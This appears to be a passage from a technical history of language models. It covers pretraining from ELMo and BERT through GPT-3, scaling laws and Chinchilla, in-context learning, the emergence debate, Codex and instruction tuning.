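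ELMo used a type of recurrent network known as an LSTM. The researchers trained it on about 30 million sentences to predict words in both directions, using the words before the target in one direction and the words after it in the other. They then froze its parameters and fed its vectors into a separate model for each task. Each task model received a weighted mixture of ELMo's layers:

ELMoₖ = *γ* Σⱼ *s*ⱼ *h*ₖ,ⱼ

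The vector *h*ₖ,ⱼ is layer *j*'s representation of word *k*. The task model learns the weights *s*ⱼ and the overall scale *γ*. The first LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech, and the second was better for telling apart the senses of a word.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing models for six tasks and set a new record on each. The largest gain was in finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, where the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8 and the error fell by about a quarter. The smallest was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the score rose from 88.0 to 88.7. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. In working out who did what to whom in a sentence, a model with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the training data as the same model without it did with 10%.

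ELMo was only one component of a model, and people still had to design the rest for each task. Howard and Ruder (2018) set out to reuse the whole pretrained network in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, as researchers already did with networks trained on ImageNet. Earlier attempts to do this with language models had often failed because the network memorised the small labelled set or lost what it had learned in pretraining.

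Their method, ULMFiT, had three stages. They trained an LSTM to predict words in 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued this training on text from the new task, such as film reviews, then added two small layers and trained the network to classify that text. To limit catastrophic forgetting, they first trained only the last layer, then added the others to the training one at a time. They also made smaller adjustments to the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge.

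With this one design, Howard and Ruder improved on the best published results in six classification tests. On film reviews, the error rate fell from 5.9% to 4.6%. With 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many, or a hundred times as many when it also learned from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. All six tests involved assigning text to a category, so they did not show whether the same approach would work for tasks with other kinds of input and output.

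### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI's GPT-1 combined full fine-tuning with the transformer. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer decoder to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books because the long, unbroken passages let the model learn to use distant context.

For each task, they copied the model, added one output layer and fine-tuned the whole copy, usually for only three passes through the labelled data. To avoid designing a new network for every kind of input, they rewrote each input as one or more sequences of tokens. If the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, they joined the two with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they made one sequence for each possible answer, containing the passage, the question and that answer, and the model scored each sequence.

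GPT-1 beat the best published results on 9 of 12 datasets, including some set by combinations of several models. It chose the right ending for 86.5% of short stories, compared with a previous best of 77.6%. On a small dataset of 2,490 sentence pairs, it scored 56.0%, below the 61.7% of an earlier model trained on several tasks.

Experiments that removed or replaced parts of GPT-1 help explain its results. The full model averaged 74.7 across eight tasks. The same transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9, and an LSTM with pretraining averaged 69.1. Both pretraining and the transformer therefore improved the score, but pretraining improved it more.

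Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-1 on some tasks before fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Its results on such tests improved steadily during pretraining, which suggested that it was learning parts of these tasks from ordinary text.

GPT-1 predicted the next token, so it could use only the words to the left, which is a handicap when the whole text is available. In "She sat on the ___ of the river", the words before the gap allow "chair" or "floor", but "of the river" points to "bank". ELMo had used both sides, but it made predictions in each direction separately. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained a transformer encoder to use both sides together in every layer.

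An encoder that can see the whole sentence cannot learn much from predicting words in it, since the answers are in plain view. BERT's training program therefore picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and asked for the originals. This masked-word objective minimises:

*L* = −Σᵢ∈ₘ ln *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x̃*)

The sum covers only the selected positions *M*, and *x̃* is the text after masking. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. According to the survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), later researchers dropped this second task because it made little difference.

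BERT's training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, according to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024). *Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Relation Extraction without Supervision* (2019) reports that the model came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters.

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with one added output layer per task and set new records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a benchmark of several language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. However, BERT had learned to fill gaps in a text rather than continue one, so its training did not prepare it to write. *Multimodal Deep Learning* notes that pretrained decoders do better than BERT when the output is a sequence of text.

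Teams using GPT-1 or BERT no longer had to design a network for each language task or train one from scratch, but they still needed labelled examples and a fine-tuned copy of the model for every task.

### Ten tasks written as questions

A few months before BERT, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) took a different approach in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, training one network on ten tasks with no parameters reserved for any of them. The tasks included translation, summarising, sentiment analysis, dialogue and turning questions into database queries.

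The network could handle such different tasks because the researchers wrote all of them as question answering, with a context, a question and an answer in every example. For translation, the context might be an English sentence and the question might ask for its German translation. For sentiment analysis, the context might be a review and the question might ask whether it was positive or negative. The questions were ordinary sentences, unlike MultiModel's fixed commands, so the researchers could pose a new classification task by writing a new question. They reported some success at classifying text with no training examples for the new task.

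This shared format made separate copies unnecessary, but people still had to supply labelled data for all ten tasks. Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI doubted that this approach could scale far enough. A model typically needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, and if each task counts as only one example, people might have to build thousands of datasets.

### GPT-2: attempting tasks without fine-tuning

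Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, proposed that ordinary web pages might already contain enough examples of different tasks for a model to learn them. A model for one task estimates *P*(output | input), but a model for many tasks has to estimate *P*(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might have to be translated or summarised. If the task, input and output are all written as text, a model can learn to do this by predicting the next token. The researchers found web pages that contained such examples by accident, including one where a speaker who disliked the word "perfume" called it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'".

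To collect varied text, OpenAI's researchers took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. After cleaning, the collection contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The researchers trained four transformers on it. The largest, GPT-2, had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the larger BERT model.

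They then tested GPT-2 without changing its parameters. For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. For translation, they gave it several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. The paper describes all the tests as zero-shot, meaning the model had not been trained on the task, although the prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples.

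GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, which test how well a model predicts text and so are close to its training task. Its results on other tasks were much weaker.

| Task and measure | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (word overlap with the correct answer) | 55 | People: 89, with a fine-tuned BERT system close behind |
| News summaries (average overlap with a human summary) | 21.4 | Best specialised system: 32.8 |
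| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
| Factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | Systems that search documents: 30 to 50% |

The first result was the most encouraging, with GPT-2 matching or beating three of four earlier systems that had learned from more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Part of its score came from simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Some test passages had appeared in GPT-2's training data, but the researchers estimated that this added at most one point.

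Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, barely below GPT-2's summaries, which often got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. Still, the score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:", so adding it did change what the model did. The French-to-English translations were too poor for practical use, but the researchers had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in it. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing words one at a time from a bilingual word list.

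Its open-ended writing was also unreliable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported repetition, abrupt changes of topic and mistakes about the world, such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects, about half the attempts were reasonable. OpenAI nevertheless held back the full model at first because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text.

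Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's results without fine-tuning as "far from use-able" and planned to fine-tune the model. For a company that needed accurate answers about documents, a fine-tuned BERT was the obvious choice because it was smaller and much better at the task. But larger versions of GPT-2 did better on most of the tests, which gave the researchers a reason to try still larger models and led to work on scaling laws and GPT-3.

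### T5: text in, text out

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced Google's T5, which kept fine-tuning but gave every task the same format. The input always began with a short label for the task, such as "translate English to German", and the output was always text. To classify a review, T5 wrote the word "positive" or "negative". To rate how similar two sentences were, it wrote a number as text, such as "3.8". T5 used the same layers and loss for both tasks, whereas BERT would have needed a different output layer for each.

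T5 used both halves of the original transformer. Its encoder could use the whole input at once, as in BERT, and its decoder wrote the output one token at a time, as in GPT-2. The researchers pretrained T5 on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, by hiding short stretches of text and having the model predict them. Given "The ferry GAP1 noon because of GAP2 weather", the model might have to write "GAP1 left before GAP2 bad". This taught it to use context on both sides of a gap and to produce text of varying length.

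Because its tasks shared a format, one set of T5 parameters could, in principle, serve many of them. People still usually fine-tuned T5 on labelled examples, and its task labels worked because the model had seen them in training. GPT-2 had no such labels and could attempt a task from whatever text a person typed, but at the end of 2019 it was seldom the better tool.

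## 2020 to 2022: larger models and tasks stated in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters. Measurements of how loss falls as language models grow had led two of the researchers, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, to predict that the improvement would continue in a much larger model.

### How loss falls with size and data

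Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They then fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss depended on the number of parameters, *N*:

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

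Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large. A similar formula held for the amount of data, where each doubling cut the loss by about 6%. The shape of the network mattered much less. One network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

Larger models and longer training both cost more compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws now use this number to decide which models they cover. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it as:

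*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4*N*.

Doubling either the model's size or the amount of training data doubles the computation needed for training, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Other developers also concentrated on size. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

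### Chinchilla and the case for more data

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. A model twice as large therefore needs twice as many training tokens.

They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The rate normally falls during training, and a run works best when it reaches its lowest point near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. To estimate the loss of a shorter run, they read the loss partway through a longer one, before the rate had fallen far enough. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have given. Many of their models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

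Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommended sizes directly by training a model close to each with 10²¹ FLOP. The model based on their own recommendation, with 2.80 billion parameters, ended with a lower loss than the 4.74-billion-parameter model based on the earlier formula.

They also fitted a formula that includes both size and data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

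The paper printed rounded constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values in its source files and reported them in *Chinchilla Scaling*: *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The table applies these values to GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusion. The last row uses corrected constants, explained below.

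| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| Size penalty (*A*/*N*ᵅ) | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Data penalty (*B*/*D*ᵝ) | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.142 |
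| Predicted loss | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Predicted loss, 2024 constants | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

These are predictions for models of each size trained on DeepMind's data, so the GPT-3 column does not give GPT-3's measured loss. It does show that some of GPT-3's compute could have been better used on more training data, because the data penalty is more than three times the size penalty. Doubling the parameters would lower the predicted loss by about 0.013, while doubling the tokens, which takes the same additional compute, would lower it by about 0.040.

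Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute as GPT-3, so Gopher is the fairer comparison. (The 6*ND* rule is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat Gopher's and Chinchilla's budgets as equal.) A difference of only 0.05 in loss came with a large difference in test results. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also needed much less compute to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

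Besiroglu and colleagues disputed the constants but not the main recommendation. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale needed about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20 and the paper's two other methods also pointed to about 20. The new fit gave about 20 as well:

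*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

The original team confirmed that the problem came from their fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The same mistake made the margins of uncertainty too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

### GPT-3 with no, one and several examples

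A lower loss does not show which tasks a model can do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models on dozens of tasks. The smallest model had 125 million parameters, and each of the eight was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Each model received either an instruction alone (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot) or several (few-shot). The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, which was usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. In one few-shot test, the prompt listed words with stray symbols between their letters, each followed by the correct word, and ended with another garbled word for the model to correct.

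The table gives some of GPT-3's results. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation (BLEU) and questions about a conversation (word overlap with the correct answer).

| Task | No examples | One | Several | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
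| French-to-English translation | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| School reading exam (RACE-h) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Removing stray symbols from words | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

GPT-3 scored far above GPT-2 on conversation questions and French-to-English translation. Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best translation score anyone had achieved. On SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A large BERT model scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, but the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0.

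Examples were especially useful when an instruction left the form of the answer unclear. In the LAMBADA benchmark, the answer is always a single word, but a language model may continue the passage beyond it. Several examples made the one-word format clear and raised GPT-3's score by 10 points, although a single example lowered it.

Larger models also gained more from examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose with model size in all three conditions, and fastest with several examples. Arithmetic improved abruptly with size. The 13-billion-parameter model answered about half of two-digit additions and subtractions correctly, while GPT-3 got 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions right. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit addition but only about 10% on five-digit sums.

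Performance on some tasks hardly improved. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word, perhaps partly because they received text as tokens, which usually contain several letters. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and guessing would give 50%. It was also weak at judging whether one sentence followed from another. Brown and colleagues suspected that such comparisons were harder for a model that reads only from left to right. They suggested training a model as large as GPT-3 that could use the text on both sides of a word, as BERT does.

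GPT-3's writing had improved more clearly. Participants tried to tell its short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognised 86% of the articles from a deliberately poor model. Longer texts from GPT-3 still repeated or contradicted themselves.

### Overlap between training and test data

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, where many test questions also appear. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to do the task. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by deleting passages that shared a run of 13 words with a test, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

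After training GPT-3, OpenAI tested whether overlap between the benchmarks and the training text had affected the model's scores. For each benchmark, researchers removed every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with the training text, then compared GPT-3's scores on this "clean" version and the full one. In a quarter of the benchmarks, the check flagged more than half the questions, but the scores usually changed very little. Many matches were harmless, such as a Wikipedia passage that appeared in the training data without the questions about it.

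Scores did fall on the clean questions for two benchmarks, by 3 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and by 2.6% on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of the 273 Winograd items. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk. They left out several tests based on Wikipedia because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

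The clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest, which weakens this method. A separate check on arithmetic is more convincing. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 in the forms they looked for. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked more like errors in calculation than in recall.

### Explanations of in-context learning

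Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer might differ between tasks. Translation must depend on pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French. Removing stray symbols looks more like new learning, because the task is unlikely to be common on the web and GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples.

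Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) developed the recognition account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In simplified form, the model's answer is an average over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

*P*(output | prompt) = Σ *P*(output | input, task) × *P*(task | prompt)

The sum covers all the possible tasks. Suppose the task is either translating into French or giving opposites, and translation is nine times as common in the training text. The prompt includes the example "hot → cold". If that pair has a probability of 0.4 under opposites and 0.001 under translation, the weights become 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for opposites and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for translation. The probability that the task is opposites rises from 10% to about 98%, which would explain why a single example can help so much.

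In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues reported evidence for this account. When they replaced the correct labels in classification examples with random ones, accuracy fell only slightly. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to identify the subject, the possible labels and the format. But *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports that large models could follow examples with swapped labels, such as "positive" attached to bad reviews, while small models largely ignored the swap. A model would not produce the swapped answers just by recognising a familiar task.

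Transformers can also learn something new from a prompt, at least in simple cases. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from randomly chosen linear functions. Given examples from a new function, the network predicted further outputs almost as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. These networks were trained specifically for this kind of problem, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-3 works the same way.

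Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for the mechanism behind in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention calculation that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text contains "Mr Okafor" and later "Mr", the head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. In small models, these heads appeared at the same point in training as the models suddenly got better at using context, and removing them made the models worse at it. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Copying a pattern is also much simpler than translating a sentence, so induction heads are probably only part of the explanation.

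### The dispute over sudden abilities

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but GPT-3's arithmetic had improved suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it.

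On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with roughly 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while the largest versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla did much better. On the word-meaning test, Chinchilla did no better than chance, as GPT-3 had. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, was able to beat chance. Like GPT-3, PaLM processed text from left to right, so the design change that Brown and colleagues had suggested was not necessary.

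Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued that nonlinear or all-or-nothing measures produce apparent jumps, while continuous measures show gradual, predictable improvement.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then 35%. A graph of that share would stay near zero and then rise suddenly, even though *p* increased by the same amount each time.

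Wei and colleagues had already noticed this possibility. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They did not think scoring explained everything, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice rather than writing a long answer.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. Two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct choice, began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level, as accuracy did. The paper therefore proposed defining emergence by loss rather than by size. Using loss also makes it easier to compare a large model trained on little text with a smaller one trained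 on more.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in much smaller models, with simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a model produces, so a jump does not necessarily mean the model has gained a useful ability. According to the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some genuine jumps might exist.

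Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps, particularly in tasks with long answers, but it does not easily explain the MMLU results. For someone using a model, the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters, since one wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong. A smooth measure could show earlier that an ability is developing, but Wei and colleagues could not use theirs to predict the scale at which the jump would occur. That scale is not fixed. Chinchilla matched or exceeded Gopher on most tests with a quarter as many parameters, and Wei and colleagues noted that better data might allow an ability to appear in a smaller model.

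### Size, amount of data and variety of data

GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2 and trained on more text from more sources, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered most. Experiments that hold some of these factors constant are more informative.

The eight models in the GPT-3 study are the best evidence on the effect of size. All were trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens, and the larger ones did better on most tasks. Increasing size alone was therefore enough to improve many abilities, including the use of examples in a prompt.

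Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of the same size on different numbers of tokens and found that training on more tokens lowered the loss. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but trained on more text, which more than made up for its smaller size. It also used a slightly better training method, which may account for part of the difference. Google's experiments with T5 show that the extra text has to be new. When the researchers kept the length of training the same but repeated a small sample a thousand times or more, scores fell.

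The effect of variety in the training text is harder to isolate. Google's researchers also trained T5 on text from different sources, keeping its design and the amount of training constant, but the sources differed in size and quality as well. News articles helped with questions about the news, and adding books to Wikipedia roughly doubled the score on a reading test that drew heavily on fiction. No source was best for everything, which suggests that a model meant for many tasks benefits from a broad mixture.

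Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on web pages also improved on books and Wikipedia as they grew, although their loss on this other text stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code alone and again found that model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. A similar formula can therefore describe a model trained on one kind of text, but a developer cannot use it to predict how many kinds of task that model will be able to do.

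The quality of the training data also matters. OpenAI's researchers reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes by filtering for text that resembled sources they considered good. They also used those sources more often, training GPT-3 on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work which found that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends on the data and methods used, and may not hold for every model.

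### Pretraining and later stages in 2025 and 2026

The Chinchilla ratio also leaves out the computation needed to use the model. Reading or writing a token takes about 2*N* operations, compared with 6*N* in training, so using a model takes as much computation as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3, that would be 900 billion tokens, which a popular chatbot can soon exceed. A company expecting heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the ratio gives. Meta trained the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

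Brown and colleagues expected that predicting text would eventually reach its limits, however large the models became. They suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers have since adopted all three. In 2025 and 2026, post-training and the compute used while answering accounted for more of the gains than they had in GPT-3's time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers were still training larger models, but also improving them by letting them write out intermediate steps before answering. It describes particularly large gains in mathematics, science and software engineering.

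In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published results from applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Pretraining was the same in all three cases, so the first gain came from post-training and the second from using more compute to answer each question.

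That extra compute can be considerable. For a model of a given size, the compute needed for an answer rises at least in proportion to its length, so writing 20,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer takes about 40 times as much compute as writing the answer alone. Unlike the compute for pretraining, it is needed again for every question, although the user can often choose a shorter answer when the question is easy.

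Pretraining still affects how much a model gains from these later stages. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only above about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, although another study soon got it to work with smaller T5 models. Better data and methods have since made both techniques useful in much smaller models. It is hard for outsiders to measure how compute is now divided between pretraining, post-training and use, because leading companies seldom publish their models' sizes or the compute they spend on each stage.

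## From 2021: learning to write code and hold a conversation

GPT-3 could write short programs from an English description, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to program. It could also answer typed questions, but the user often had to arrange the prompt carefully. OpenAI at first worked on these weaknesses separately, training some models on computer code and others to follow written instructions. In 2022 it built a new series of instruction-following models from a code-trained model, and it developed ChatGPT from that series.

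### Codex

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on Python programs from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They collected files from 54 million public projects and kept 159 gigabytes after removing files that looked machine-generated. The resulting Codex models still predicted the next token, but now in code. Codex was therefore a specialised copy of a general model, much like the fine-tuned copies of BERT. A separate version ran GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

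Earlier researchers had often scored generated programs by their overlap with a reference solution, as BLEU does for translations. Overlap is a poor measure because two very different programs can do the same thing, and a single wrong character can stop a program from working. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones.

They ran the programs instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each giving the name and inputs of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The problems have about eight tests each on average. One problem is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so the input [1, 2, 3] should produce [2, 3, 4]. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises.

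They also measured how often Codex solved a problem when it had several attempts. For each problem they generated *n* = 200 programs, counted the number *c* that passed the tests, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen programs was correct:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 2 out of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

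The table shows the average over all the problems. The last row comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) and is for a later OpenAI model.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 type, 12 billion parameters | 0% | – |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |
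| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 92.1% |

GPT-J was a general text model from another developer, but code from GitHub made up 8% of its training data, which was enough for it to solve some problems. Codex-S had extra training on correct, self-contained functions, which closely resembled the test problems.

Codex had a 90% chance of writing correct code in one attempt when the task was to add 1 to each number in a list, but a 0.5% chance when the task was to unscramble text in which each group of three letters had been rotated. With 100 independent attempts at the second task, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

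The score for 100 attempts relied on tests to pick out a correct program, and a programmer without tests has to choose in some other way. When the researchers instead chose the program to which Codex-S gave the highest average log-probability per token, the chosen programs solved 44.5% of the problems, much closer to the result for one attempt than to the result for 100. Codex also had trouble with descriptions of many successive operations, and sometimes applied an operation to the wrong variable.

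Chen and colleagues found that models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models trained on code from scratch but ended up no better. They had expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, since the problems were in English. They suggested that there was so much code that starting from GPT-3 no longer mattered to the final result.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A base model has had only pretraining, so it continues whatever text it receives. Suppose someone types "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" On the web, that sentence might begin a list of household questions or a forum post about a ruined carpet, so a base model might continue with "How do I get candle wax off a table?" or "I've already tried salt". Both are reasonable predictions, but neither answers the question. Adding "Answer:" to the end of the prompt makes advice about the stain much more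 likely.

In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model. The model gave usable answers on many language tests when the prompt ended with "Answer". Without that word, the share of usable answers fell sharply on most of the tests.

Instruction tuning addresses the problem by fine-tuning a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its correct response. *The Natural Language Decathlon* had already written ten tasks as questions in 2018, but its network had no large-scale pretraining as a language model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets. It tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task left out of the fine-tuning. When neither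 model had worked examples in its prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On several of them, it also beat GPT-3 when only GPT-3 had examples.

The number of datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions all contributed to FLAN's success. A similar project produced T0. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often outperformed models many times its size. Its developers also found that phrasing the tasks in many different ways was important.

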